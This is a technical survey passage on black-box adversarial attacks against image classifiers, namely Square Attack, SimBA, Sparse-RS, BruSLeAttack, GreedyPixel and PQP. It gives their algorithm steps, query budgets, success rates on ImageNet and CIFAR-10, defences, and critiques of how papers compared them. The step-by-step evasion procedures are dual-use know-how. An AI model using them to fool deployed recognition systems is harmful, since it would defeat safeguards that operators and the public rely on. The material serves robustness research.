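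The first squares cover 5% of the image, so they are 50 pixels wide in a 224 by 224 picture. With a budget of 10,000 queries, Andriushchenko and colleagues halve the area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. The squares are 35 pixels wide after the first halving, 18 after the third and 3 after the last. Large squares can change the scores a lot early on, while the pattern is still random. Later, a large square would undo more progress than it makes, so the search uses smaller ones to adjust details. The schedule scales with the budget, so a run planned for 10,000 queries and stopped at 1,000 shrinks its squares more slowly than one planned for 1,000.

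An L2 bound limits the combined size of all the changes, so the attack cannot push every value to a fixed limit. It starts from a tiling of square patterns, scaled so that the L2 norm is exactly ε. In each iteration it picks two windows, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the norm this frees to strengthen the perturbation in the other, where it combines the existing perturbation with a new pattern. Each new pattern has two halves of opposite sign, each strongest at its centre and fading outward. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that the perturbation keeps its full L2 norm after every iteration, before clipping to valid pixel values.

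### Why full-size squares save queries

SimBA builds up its perturbation step by step. With steps of 0.2, it would need about 9,400 accepted steps to reach an L2 norm of 19.4. Square Attack reaches that size with its initial stripes alone, and every later query tests a perturbation as large as the bound allows. On VGG-16-BN, a 16-layer network, the median successful attack took a single query, so the stripes were enough for at least half of the images it fooled.

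Andriushchenko and colleagues tested each design choice on ResNet-50 by replacing one element at a time. Every variant succeeded on all 1,000 images, so the variants differ only in query count.

| Shape of each change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | One per channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
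| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per channel | Random noise | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The version of Square Attack that changes scattered pixels with independent signs keeps little more than the striped start and the full-size changes, yet it needed 401 queries on average, compared with 727 for Bandits on the same network under the same bound. Bandits also failed on 1.4% of images. Much of the reduction in queries therefore comes from working at the edge of the bound. Grouping the changed pixels into a rectangle gives the largest further reduction, from 339 queries to 93, and making the rectangle a square removes only 20 more.

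*Square Attack* attributes the advantage of squares to the way convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters over the image, each covering perhaps 3 by 3 pixels at a time. A filter's output can change most when every pixel beneath it changes. With 36 pixels to alter, an attacker can cover 16 complete 3 by 3 windows using a 6 by 6 square, 10 using a 3 by 12 strip, and none using a 2 by 18 strip. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of pixels, the shape closest to a square contains the most windows.

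This argument concerns only the largest possible change in the first layer. A filter's output changes that much only if the signs of the perturbation match those of the filter's weights, and a solid tint often won't match them. Results in *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) also suggest that Square Attack doesn't need the model to use sliding filters. At the smaller bound of 8/255, it fooled ViT-B/16 on all 100 test images. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into separate 16 by 16 patches instead of sliding small filters over it.

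Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this kind of random search converges, meaning that the gradient at the best point found becomes arbitrarily small, but their proof leaves out the perturbation bound and assumes a smooth loss. It applies to squares with an independent sign at every pixel, the variant that averaged 153 queries, but not to the faster version with solid tints, which violates one of its assumptions.

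*Superpixel Attack* (2025) notes that the earlier Parsimonious attack also tries only values at the edge of the bound. But it takes its squares from a fixed grid, while Square Attack can place them anywhere. On Inception-v3, Parsimonious averaged 722 queries and Square Attack averaged 197.

### Stripes and blocks in the picture

The features that save queries also make the perturbation visible. At ε = 0.05, each channel changes by about 13 of the 255 levels. Where two squares of opposite sign meet, the perturbation jumps by twice that, about 25 levels, along a straight edge. The edge may be hard to see in foliage or gravel, but in a clear sky or on a plain wall it shows up as the side of a coloured block.

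Adversarial images that take many queries to find look different from those found quickly. The median successful run on ResNet-50 ends after 11 queries, one for the stripes and ten for squares that each cover 5% of the image. Even if the attack kept all ten squares and none overlapped, half the image would still be striped. A run that lasts thousands of queries replaces most of the stripes with overlapping blocks of many sizes. The perturbation has the same L-infinity norm and nearly the same L2 norm throughout a run, so neither norm reflects this difference.

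PSNR measures the total change to an image, which is much larger for Square Attack, but not how the change looks. For a 224 by 224 image, SimBA's average L2 norm of 3.98 corresponds to 39.8 dB, and SimBA-DCT's 3.06 to 42.1 dB. Square Attack's pattern at ε = 0.05 gives 26.0 dB, apart from a small correction for clipped pixels. On a flat background, SSIM might even give the blocks a higher score than the stripes, because most of its windows inside a 50-pixel square would contain only a uniform shift in brightness, while the stripes add texture everywhere.

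*Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) compares Square Attack with GS-PowerHP, a general-purpose optimiser, on 100 images each from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Square Attack succeeded on every image, while GS-PowerHP succeeded on every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image but not every ImageNet image. GS-PowerHP left substantially smaller perturbations and images more similar to the originals. The difference in perturbation size is unsurprising because the attacks have different goals. Square Attack stops at its first success and has no step that reduces the perturbation.

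### What a change of norm or classifier costs

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images with a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Their query counts include only successful attacks.

| Bound | Classifier | Success | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.05 | VGG-16-BN | 100% | 31 | 1 |
| L-infinity 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 | 11 |
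| L-infinity 0.05 | Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 | 24 |
| L2 5 | VGG-16-BN | 99.2% | 377 | 109 |
| L2 5 | ResNet-50 | 99.3% | 616 | 170 |
| L2 5 | Inception-v3 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 385 |

*Back in Black*, a survey by Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), gives a success rate of 92.2% for the last row, but the original paper reports a failure rate of 7.1%, which means a success rate of 92.9%. The survey also lists Square Attack's success rates as measured without a query limit, although the 10,000-query cap applied to all of them.

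The mean query count under the L2 bound is about 12 times as high as under the L-infinity bound on VGG-16-BN, 8 times on ResNet-50 and 6 times on Inception-v3. Most of this increase is probably because the L2 bound allows only smaller perturbations, rather than because L2 constraints are inherently harder. On a 224 by 224 image, the L-infinity bound of 0.05 permits an L2 norm nearly four times the L2 bound of 5. On the larger images that Inception-v3 takes, it permits more than five times the L2 bound.

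Changing the classifier has a smaller effect. Under the L-infinity bound, Inception-v3 takes 2.7 times as many queries on average as ResNet-50. Under the L2 bound the ratio is only 1.8, but it excludes the 7.1% of Inception-v3 images on which the attack failed after using all 10,000 queries.

The same selection effect complicates the comparison with SimBA. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SimBA-DCT and Bandits under the L2 bound of 5, then recalculated the averages using only the images on which all three attacks had succeeded.

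| Classifier | Attack | Failures | Mean queries, own successes | Mean queries, shared successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Bandits | 6.8% | 939 | 635 |
| ResNet-50 | SimBA-DCT | 12.7% | 582 | 563 |
| ResNet-50 | Square Attack | 0.7% | 616 | 287 |
| Inception-v3 | Bandits | 9.8% | 1,486 | 536 |
| Inception-v3 | SimBA-DCT | 35.5% | 651 | 647 |
| Inception-v3 | Square Attack | 7.1% | 1,100 | 352 |

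On Inception-v3, SimBA-DCT used 651 queries and Square Attack used 1,100, but each figure counts only the images that the attack fooled. SimBA-DCT failed on five times as many images, and the ones it missed were mostly hard. On the images that all three attacks fooled, Square Attack needed only 352 queries. Guo and colleagues had found that SimBA-DCT used about a quarter as many queries as Bandits, but in this comparison it used only 11% fewer on ResNet-50 and 21% more on Inception-v3, and it failed more often on both.

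SimBA's norm formula explains most of these failures. At the recommended step size of 0.2, the attack reaches an L2 norm of 5 after (5/0.2)² = 625 accepted steps. If nearly every cosine direction helps, at 1.4 to 1.5 queries each, this happens within about 1,000 queries. The attack then has to stop, with about 9,000 queries left in its budget. A step size of 0.1 would allow 2,500 accepted steps under the same bound, so some of the failed attacks would probably succeed, but with more queries. The original paper set no fixed L2 bound, so SimBA-DCT could continue past 5, which helps explain its 97.8% success rate there on the same type of network.

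### Robustness tests and defended classifiers

Square Attack has also become a standard check on defences. The usual white-box test, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps along the true gradient and returns to the permitted region, so it can fail when that gradient is misleading.

Andriushchenko and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST classifier whose training included adversarial examples under an L-infinity bound. They attacked it under an L2 bound of 2 and measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after the attack.

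| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% |
| SimBA | 87.6% |
| Bandits | 80.1% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% |

An evaluator who used only PGD would have judged the classifier more than three times as robust as Square Attack showed it to be. SimBA would have overestimated its robustness even more, so a score-only attack is a good check on misleading gradients only if it also searches well.

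On another defended MNIST classifier, under an L-infinity bound, Square Attack lowered the best known estimate of robust accuracy from 93.33% to 92.58%. This took 50 restarts of up to 20,000 queries each, or as many as a million queries for an image that was never misclassified. That many queries is realistic for a tester who owns the classifier but not for an attacker who pays per query. AutoAttack, a widely used set of robustness tests, includes Square Attack alongside gradient-based methods.

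A defence can also exploit the rule for keeping changes. *Random Logit Scaling* multiplies all the logits by a new random number at each query, which varies the margin without changing the top label. The attack compares each new margin with the lowest so far, so one query with a small multiplier can produce a margin so low that the attack rejects later changes that are real improvements. With multipliers between 0.5 and 1,000, Square Attack's success rate on ResNet-50 fell from 100% to 48.5%. The mean query count also fell, from 74 to 14, because nearly all the remaining successes were on images that the attack could fool right away.

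The attacker can respond by querying each candidate several times and averaging the scores. On CIFAR-10, with multipliers between 0.5 and 10 and a limit of 1,000 iterations, Square Attack succeeded on 40.5% of images with one query per candidate. Averaging ten queries per candidate raised this to 55.5%, but the mean number of queries per successful attack rose from 47 to 5,164.

### Baselines in 2025 and 2026

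Researchers still use both attacks as reference points, and Square Attack's original results have been replicated. *Random Logit Scaling* repeated the L-infinity test on an undefended ResNet-50 with the same bound and query cap, and again found 100% success. Square Attack needed a mean of 74.16 queries, compared with 73 in the original test. In the repeated test, SignHunter averaged 314 queries and NES averaged 1,406.

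SimBA's results vary more with the set-up. Tariolle and Yger ran SimBA and Square Attack on 100 images for each of five ImageNet classifiers, with an L-infinity bound of 8/255 and a limit of 10,000 iterations. They ran SimBA with cosine waves in 8-by-8-pixel blocks and replaced Square Attack's margin loss with cross-entropy, which here depends only on the true class's probability.

| Classifier | SimBA | Square Attack, cross-entropy |
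|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 77% | 100% |
| ResNet-18 | 85% | 100% |
| VGG-16 | 84% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 43% | 81% |
| ViT-B/16 | 46% | 100% |

SimBA's 43% success rate on ResNet-50 is less than half the rate in the original paper. The original SimBA had no tight limit on changes to individual pixel values, whereas this test capped each change at 8/255. SimBA could also use more queries than Square Attack in this test, since each of its iterations can take two queries and each of Square Attack's takes one.

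Tariolle and Yger attribute part of the failure to the loss. SimBA lowers the true class's probability without controlling which classes gain it. With 1,000 classes, the probability can spread across many wrong ones without any of them overtaking the true class. Tariolle and Yger let each attack run briefly, then switched it to a targeted attack on whichever wrong class was most probable. On ResNet-50, SimBA's success rate rose from 43% to 70%, and Square Attack's from 81% to 94%. Choosing the target at random did much worse than using no target, with success rates of 14% for SimBA and 53% for Square Attack.

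Square Attack doesn't need this correction with its own margin loss, which already includes the strongest rival class. In a longer test of 15,000 iterations on ResNet-50, it succeeded on 98.7% of images with the margin loss and 85.0% with cross-entropy. Adding the switch to the margin version changed nothing. Running Square Attack with cross-entropy can therefore make a competing method look better than it is.

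The choice of baseline can also change the size of a paper's main result. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) studies groups of people who pool their queries to train a proxy of a classifier, then use it to alter their own inputs. The group's advantage over a person acting alone was smaller when the lone attacker used Square Attack instead of SimBA, but with 500 queries each, 37 members were still enough to beat the lone attacker. The Square Attack was targeted and used the margin loss, and the paper acknowledges that cross-entropy could have made the lone attacker stronger. In a targeted attack, cross-entropy raises the chosen class's score relative to all the others, and Andriushchenko and colleagues chose it for their targeted version of Square Attack.

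## BruSLeAttack and GreedyPixel: changing few pixels

Square Attack changes every value in the image a little, while a sparse attack changes only a few pixels but changes them a great deal, often to pure red, black or white. In *Sparse-RS*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) accept that such changes are visible but argue that they don't alter what the picture shows.

Both kinds of attack can produce perturbations that have the same L2 norm but look different. Turning 50 pixels of a 224 by 224 image from black to white gives about the same norm as changing every color value by 8/255, but the first change leaves 50 white dots and the second leaves a faint grain.

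A sparse attack has to choose which pixels to change as well as their new colours, and there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ ways to pick 50 pixels out of 50,176. The gradient is a poor guide to these choices because it measures the effect of tiny changes to pixel values, while a sparse attack makes a few very large changes.

### From one pixel to fifty

Su, Vargas and Sakurai showed in 2019 that changing a single pixel, the extreme case, is enough to fool a classifier on some small images. Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024) reran that attack in *BruSLeAttack* on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image. It succeeded on 19.5% of images when it changed one pixel, 41.9% when it changed three and 62.3% when it changed five.

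CornerSearch, also from 2019, is more systematic. It tries setting each pixel to each of the eight colours in which every channel is either at zero or at its maximum. As Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attack then sorts these single-pixel changes by their effect on the scores and combines the most promising. On a 224 by 224 image, the first stage alone takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries.

Sparse-RS, by mostly the same team as Square Attack, replaces the exhaustive first stage with random search. It starts with k random pixels, each set to one of the eight extreme colours. In each iteration it restores some of them to their original colours, alters the same number of other pixels, and keeps the swap if the margin falls. The number of pixels swapped decreases over the run, as does the size of the squares in Square Attack. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16-BN on every image, with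 a mean of 171 queries and a median of 25.

ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8% of test images when Sparse-RS was allowed 50 pixels and 10,000 queries. CornerSearch reached 72.0% with 600,000 queries, on a smaller sample. A version of PGD adapted to sparse changes reached 81.2%, even though it had the classifier's true gradients. These percentages include images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so they are slightly higher than the success rates would be, but this effect is too small to explain the differences between the attacks.

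### BruSLeAttack: learning which pixels to keep

Sparse-RS keeps no record of which pixels have mattered so far. BruSLeAttack does, and it also stops searching over colours:

1. Generate a random image of the same size as the original, in which every channel of every pixel is either 0 or 1. This image stays fixed for the whole attack.
2. Draw ten random masks, each selecting exactly B pixels. For each mask, copy the selected pixels from the random image into the original and query the result. Keep the mask with the lowest loss.
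3. Retain some of the mask's pixels, favouring those with high influence scores, and replace the rest with new ones.
4. Query the new image and accept the new mask if the loss has fallen.
5. Update the influence scores and return to step 3, until the attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

The influence score of a pixel is

w = (a + 0.01) / (n + 0.01),

where n counts the rounds in which the old or the new mask contained the pixel, and a counts the times that the attack took the pixel out and the loss failed to fall. Suppose two pixels have each featured in 20 rounds. Taking out the first failed to help eight times, so its score is 8.01/20.01, or 0.40. Taking out the second failed to help once, so its score is 0.05, and the attack is much more likely to replace it. A pixel that no mask has yet contained scores 0.01/0.01 = 1, which steers the choice of new pixels towards untried ones.

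Vo and colleagues present this as Bayesian inference. They model the chance of selecting each pixel with a Dirichlet distribution, the usual Bayesian description of unknown probabilities over a set of categories. The standard update adds the number of observations in each category to that category's parameter. Here, the update adds w − 1, which is never positive, to a starting value of 1, so the parameter always equals w. It's better to think of w as a running score than as a full posterior.

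Fixing the colours leaves one option per pixel instead of eight, which divides the number of possible perturbations for a set of 50 pixels by 8⁵⁰, or about 10⁴⁵. Surprisingly, this reduction doesn't help by itself. When Vo and colleagues gave Sparse-RS a fixed random image too, its success rate in targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with 500 pixels and 4,000 queries, fell from 69.3% to 67.3%. BruSLeAttack reached 88.6%, so most of its advantage must come from how it chooses pixels.

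BruSLeAttack also uses contrast to choose new pixels. It multiplies each candidate's score by the difference between its original and replacement colours, because a larger change moves the image further towards the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 this raised the success rate by about one percentage point or less. It probably also makes the changed pixels easier to see, since it favours a white pixel on a dark coat over a white pixel on snow.

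B stays fixed throughout the attack, so an evaluator can vary the number of pixels and the number of queries separately. The table gives BruSLeAttack's success rates in untargeted attacks on ImageNet.

| Pixels changed | ResNet-50, 1,000 queries | ResNet-50, 5,000 queries | Vision transformer, 1,000 queries | Vision transformer, 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.04%) | 58.8% | 72.4% | 31.2% | 46.7% |
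| 40 (0.08%) | 77.4% | 90.8% | 50.6% | 74.6% |
| 80 (0.16%) | 89.4% | 98.4% | 68.6% | 90.0% |
| 100 (0.2%) | 92.2% | 98.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |

On both classifiers, doubling the number of changed pixels from 20 to 40 raises the success rate more than making five times as many queries. The transformer is harder to fool, and Vo and colleagues suggest this is because it relates distant parts of the image to one another, so a few changed pixels affect it less.

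BruSLeAttack's lead over Sparse-RS is modest in these untargeted tests. With 100 pixels and 5,000 queries, its success rate is 98.6% against 95.4% for Sparse-RS on ResNet-50, and 92.6% against 92.2% on the transformer. The gap is wider for targeted attacks. With 500 pixels and 10,000 queries, BruSLeAttack succeeded in 86.8% of targeted attacks on the transformer and Sparse-RS in 74.3%. Vo and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on Google's image-recognition service, with 250 pixels and up to 5,000 queries. BruSLeAttack succeeded on all ten images, using between 99 and about 3,800 queries, while Sparse-RS failed on at least four. In 2026, *Random Logit Scaling* still described BruSLeAttack as the state of the art among sparse score-based attacks.

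Training a classifier to resist faint changes gives uneven protection against sparse ones. Under a 100-pixel attack with 5,000 queries, an undefended ResNet-50 kept 1.0% accuracy. A version trained on adversarial examples with an L-infinity bound kept 11.8%, and one trained with an L2 bound kept 66.4%. The L-infinity bound limits how much each pixel can change, so the training examples never included a pixel that turned from black to white.

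### GreedyPixel: eight colours per pixel

Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, go back to trying eight colours at each pixel, as CornerSearch did, but they apply each improvement immediately. Their attack, first released in January 2025 and later revised, can run with or without an L-infinity bound:

1. On a substitute model, compute the gradient of the margin loss for the original image. For each pixel, add up the absolute values of the gradient over the three colour channels, then sort the pixels from the largest sum to the smallest. This takes no queries.
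2. Go to the next pixel on the list. Each of its three channels can move up or down by ε, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. Query all eight.
3. If the best of the eight gives a lower margin than the current image, apply it. Otherwise leave the pixel as it is.
4. Stop as soon as the margin is negative or the query budget runs out. After the last pixel, start again at the top of the list.

GreedyPixel uses the substitute model only to set the order in which it tries pixels, and it keeps or rejects each change based on the attacked classifier's scores. A poor substitute therefore slows the attack but doesn't make it keep unhelpful changes. On ResNet-50, with a bound of 4/255 and 20,000 queries per image, GreedyPixel succeeded on 54.9% of images with pixels in random order and on 60.0% with the substitute's order. Ordering pixels by the attacked classifier's gradient would have given 86.1%,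 so the substitute achieved only about a sixth of the possible gain over random order.

Wang and colleagues chose adversarially trained substitute models. These models' gradients tend to concentrate on edges and textures, where a viewer is less likely to notice a changed pixel.

GreedyPixel justifies trying only +ε and −ε with an analysis of 1,000 successful examples from AutoAttack, in which 70% of the changes on CIFAR-10 were at one of these extremes. On ImageNet the figure was 42%, so the restriction excludes much of what a strong white-box attack does there.

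### How near to the best perturbation?

Wang and colleagues write that GreedyPixel "asymptotically approaches the global optimum", meaning the lowest loss that any combination of +ε and −ε changes could give. Their proof shows only that repeated passes eventually reach an image that no change to one pixel can improve, because each accepted change lowers the loss and there are finitely many combinations.

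Such an image can be far from the best one. Suppose the margin is 0.5, changing either pixel A or pixel B alone raises it to 0.6, and changing both lowers it to −0.2. GreedyPixel tries each change separately and rejects both. Once a full pass changes nothing, every later pass repeats the same rejections, so GreedyPixel never finds the adversarial example.

The GreedyPixel paper also states that a single pass rules out any further single-pixel improvement, which is not true in general. Changing one pixel may make a previously useless change to another pixel useful, and the attack can detect this only when it revisits that other pixel. With 20,000 queries on an ImageNet image, it never revisits any pixel.

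The claim is more plausible under a small bound. One pass would find the best combination if each pixel contributed to the margin independently of the others, which may be roughly true for changes of 4/255. The results on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers are consistent with this. White-box AutoAttack succeeded on 16.7%, 14.2% and 21.8% of images, and GreedyPixel succeeded on 16.5%, 14.0% and 21.4% when it used the classifiers' own gradients to order the pixels.

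Without a bound, the same test counts against the claim. Wang and colleagues turned off the early stop and allowed 20,000 queries, enough for about 2.4 passes over a CIFAR-10 image, so GreedyPixel could change every pixel. It still failed on 15.4%, 17.3% and 6.8% of images. Turning the image into an eight-colour picture of a different object would almost certainly have changed the label, so the attack must have got stuck or been far from finished.

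In ordinary use the question hardly matters, because GreedyPixel stops at the first negative margin and makes no attempt to push the loss lower.

### What a pass costs

One pass takes eight queries per pixel, which is 32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10 and 224 × 224 × 8 = 401,408 on ImageNet, as many as the first stage of CornerSearch. In their main tests, Wang and colleagues cap the attack at 20,000 queries, which is enough to cover every CIFAR-10 pixel twice but only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture, or 5%. They also tested higher caps on ResNet-50, with a bound of 4/255.

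| Query cap | Pixels within reach | Success | Mean queries | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2,500 (5%) | 60.0% | 13,152 | 0.0002 |
| 50,000 | 6,250 (12%) | 89.2% | 19,598 | 0.0004 |
| 100,000 | 12,500 (25%) | 98.1% | 21,816 | 0.0005 |
| 400,000 | 50,000 (nearly 100%) | 99.9% | 23,003 | 0.0005 |

Image resolution accounts for most of the failures at the lowest query cap. With the same cap of 20,000 queries, the success rate on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet images was 98.8%, with a mean of 2,957 queries.

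The mean query counts in the table make sense only if they include failed images at the full cap. Raising the cap from 50,000 to 100,000 queries let the attack succeed on another 8.9% of the images. Each of those images needed more than 50,000 queries, but if the means covered only successes, their average would be about 44,000. With failures counted as 20,000 queries each, successful attacks under the 20,000 cap averaged about 8,600 queries, or roughly 1,070 pixels visited.

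GreedyPixel uses many queries but produces a very small perturbation. Changing 2,500 pixels by 4/255 in every channel gives an L2 norm of √7,500 × 4/255, or about 1.36, so no image in the main test can exceed that. Even at the highest query cap, the mean L2 norm cannot be above about 1.5. SimBA averaged 3.98 on ResNet-50, and Square Attack at ε = 0.05 reaches 19.4. The closest match is ZOO, with a mean of 1.199 on a different network. ZOO succeeded on 88.9% of images with up to 384,000 queries each, and GreedyPixel on 99.9% with up to 400,000, though most images needed far fewer. Much of the reduction in queries since 2017 disappears when an attack has to keep its changes as small as ZOO's.

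### The results with and without a bound

The main tests used 1,000 images from each dataset and a cap of 20,000 queries. In the unbounded tests, BruSLeAttack could change 50 pixels on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10. The table also includes the competing attack with the highest success rate under the bound. On ImageNet this was GFCS, which combines gradients from a substitute model with score queries. On CIFAR-10 it was MCG, which trains a generator of perturbations in advance.

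| Classifier | Bound | Attack | Success | Mean queries | LPIPS | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | GreedyPixel | 60.0% | 13,152 | 0.0002 | about 1 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4/255 | GFCS | 42.2% | 12,217 | 0.0229 | 0.978 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | GreedyPixel | 99.9% | 980 | 0.0232 | 0.985 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | None | BruSLeAttack | 98.0% | 913 | 0.0616 | 0.977 |
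| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 4/255 | GreedyPixel | 37.8% | 16,096 | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 4/255 | GFCS | 24.0% | 15,769 | 0.0239 | 0.978 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | None | GreedyPixel | 100% | 1,620 | 0.0341 | 0.978 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet | None | BruSLeAttack | 98.6% | 1,509 | 0.0641 | 0.977 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | GreedyPixel | 100% | 1,997 | 0.0002 | 0.995 |
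| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | MCG | 99.5% | 745 | 0.0013 | 0.978 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | None | GreedyPixel | 100% | 318 | 0.0023 | 0.964 |
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | None | BruSLeAttack | 98.7% | 367 | 0.0168 | 0.876 |

Removing the bound cuts GreedyPixel's mean query count on ResNet-50 from 13,152 to 980 and raises success from 60.0% to 99.9%, but it makes LPIPS about a hundred times larger. Wang and colleagues asked 30 participants which altered images they could not tell from the originals. With the bound, 49 of GreedyPixel's 50 ImageNet images passed, compared with 43 for GFCS. Without it, 20 of GreedyPixel's 50 passed, compared with 2 for BruSLeAttack. On CIFAR-10, where a single pixel takes up far more of the image, removing the bound lowered GreedyPixel's count from 47 of 50 to 4.

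Under the bound, GreedyPixel is not especially sparse on small images. It averages 1,997 queries on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to visiting about 250 pixels, or a quarter of the image. When Wang and colleagues restricted it to 10% of the pixels, its success rate fell from 100% to 29.9%, and with half the pixels it was 97.6%. The attack needs many pixels because each can change by only 4/255 and so has little influence.

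### Were the comparisons fair?

Leaving failed images out of a visual score can make an attack look better than it is, so it matters which images Wang and colleagues averaged over. Three of the other attacks they compared with their own, DeCoW, OPS and GAA, build their perturbations entirely on a substitute model and never query the attacked classifier, so they produce the same altered images for every classifier. Their LPIPS and SSIM scores are identical for ResNet-50, the vision transformer and VGG19, even though DeCoW's success rate, for example, ranges from 3.8% to 36.6%. An average over successes alone would have covered different images for each classifier, so these scores must include failures.

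If GreedyPixel's scores follow the same rule, its LPIPS of 0.0002 on ResNet-50 includes the 40% of images on which it failed. It spent its whole budget on those images, so they probably have the most changed pixels and make the average worse. The score still comes from attacks limited to 20,000 queries. When GreedyPixel fools nearly all the images, its LPIPS rises to 0.0005, which is far below the 0.0343 of white-box AutoAttack.

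The choice of baselines under the bound is weaker. DeCoW, OPS and GAA use no queries, so their success rates of 8.0% to 19.5% on ResNet-50 are of little use for judging an attack that makes thousands. SQBA, a fifth baseline on ImageNet, was designed for attackers who see only the top label, and GFCS is the only one of the five that uses scores. The comparison omits Square Attack and SignHunter, although both are natural baselines under an L-infinity bound. In Tariolle and Yger's test, Square Attack with its margin loss fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images within 15,000 iterations. That test used a bound of 8/255, twice as large, so it doesn't show which attack would do better at 4/255, but it makes the 60.0% success rate look less impressive than the comparison with GFCS does.

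BruSLeAttack is a suitable comparison for the unbounded version of GreedyPixel, but the two attacks had different limits. BruSLeAttack could change 50 pixels and always changed all of them, even when changing five would have fooled the classifier. GreedyPixel had no limit on pixels and stopped as soon as it succeeded. Its mean of 980 queries means that it visited about 122 pixels per image, so it may well have changed more than 50 on average while changing very few in the easy images. That difference could explain much of the gap in LPIPS, along with GreedyPixel's tendency to change textured areas and BruSLeAttack's tendency to change areas of strong contrast. A fairer test would run BruSLeAttack with 10, 20 and then 50 pixels on each image, score the first success, and count the queries from every run.

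The query counts may also differ more than they appear to. If BruSLeAttack's mean of 913 includes its failures at 20,000 queries each, as GreedyPixel's does, the 2% of images on which it failed contribute 400 of those queries. In that case, BruSLeAttack needed only about 520 queries per success, against about 960 for GreedyPixel.

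## PQP, Saliency Attack and SPARC: choosing where to alter the image

GreedyPixel's changes are hard to see partly because they tend to fall on edges and textures, where a small change is less visible than on a smooth surface. This effect is called visual masking. An attacker can therefore make changes less visible by choosing where to put them. PQP alters pixels where noise has little effect on SSIM. Saliency Attack alters the main object, and SPARC alters the patches that contribute most to the classifier's confidence.

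### Why texture hides a change

The L0, L2 and L-infinity norms ignore position, so moving a perturbation from gravel to sky leaves all three the same. SSIM does depend on position. Suppose an attacker adds random noise of variance v to a window whose pixels have variance σ². The noise barely changes the average brightness and is unrelated to the texture, so the SSIM formula reduces to

SSIM = (2σ² + C₂) / (2σ² + v + C₂).

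Raising or lowering each pixel by 0.05 at random gives v = 0.0025. In a flat grey window, σ² is zero and SSIM falls to about 0.26. In a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, σ² is 0.04 and SSIM stays at 0.97. PSNR is 26.0 dB in both cases.

Masking matters more for score-only attacks than for white-box ones. *Perception Improvement for Free* (2020) notes that white-box perturbations can be so small that their placement is barely noticeable, while black-box attacks need larger ones. It adds that spreading distortion uniformly is poorly suited to human vision. Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *Towards Imperceptible and Robust Adversarial Example Attacks against Neural Networks*, also object that attacks built on simple distance measures leave easily detected changes.

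Tran, Lu and Zhang's *Exploiting the local parabolic landscapes of adversarial losses* compares four pictures that several attacks had altered by about the same L2 norm, 12. Bandits left a fine grain that blended into the background and was the least visible. The paper's own attack, BABIES, adds broad cosine waves, which showed up as ripples on light backgrounds. Square Attack's blocks were generally even more noticeable.

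### PQP: noise where SSIM tolerates it

*Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers* (Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues, 2019) uses the gradient of SSIM to decide which pixels to change, then queries the classifier to decide which changes to keep. A score-only attacker needs many queries to estimate the gradient of the classifier's loss, but can compute the SSIM gradient without any, because SSIM depends only on the original and altered images. The paper computes the SSIM gradient by writing the formula as a small network, with one convolutional layer for the local averages followed by some arithmetic, and running backpropagation through it.

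Their attack, PQP, works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of SSIM at the current image and keep the 66% of pixels where it is smallest.
2. Pick 20 of these pixels at random and shift each by one of the 256 brightness levels, up or down. All three colour channels of a pixel move the same way, which avoids abrupt changes of hue.
3. Query the image with this pattern added and with it subtracted.
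4. Keep whichever version lowers the loss more. If neither lowers it, draw new pixels. After 20 failed draws, accept the better version anyway, to escape a dead end.
5. Repeat until the attack succeeds or SSIM falls below 0.95, which counts as a failure.

The original image has an SSIM of exactly 1, the maximum, so the SSIM gradient is zero at every pixel. The first choice of pixels is therefore effectively random, and SSIM guides the attack only from the second round on.

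Whole-level steps also survive rounding to 8 bits, which can erase the tiny fractional changes that other attacks rely on. This matters because many services accept only 8-bit image files. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with the demanding goal of raising the class that initially scored lowest to 90% confidence.

| Attack | Rounding and SSIM limit | Success | Mean queries | SSIM | PSNR |
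|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, pixel by pixel | Yes | 99.0% | 26,639 | 0.991 | 42.7 dB |
| Finite differences, random groups | Yes | 95.8% | 5,467 | 0.985 | 40.8 dB |
| NES | Yes | 8.7% | Not given | Not given | Not given |
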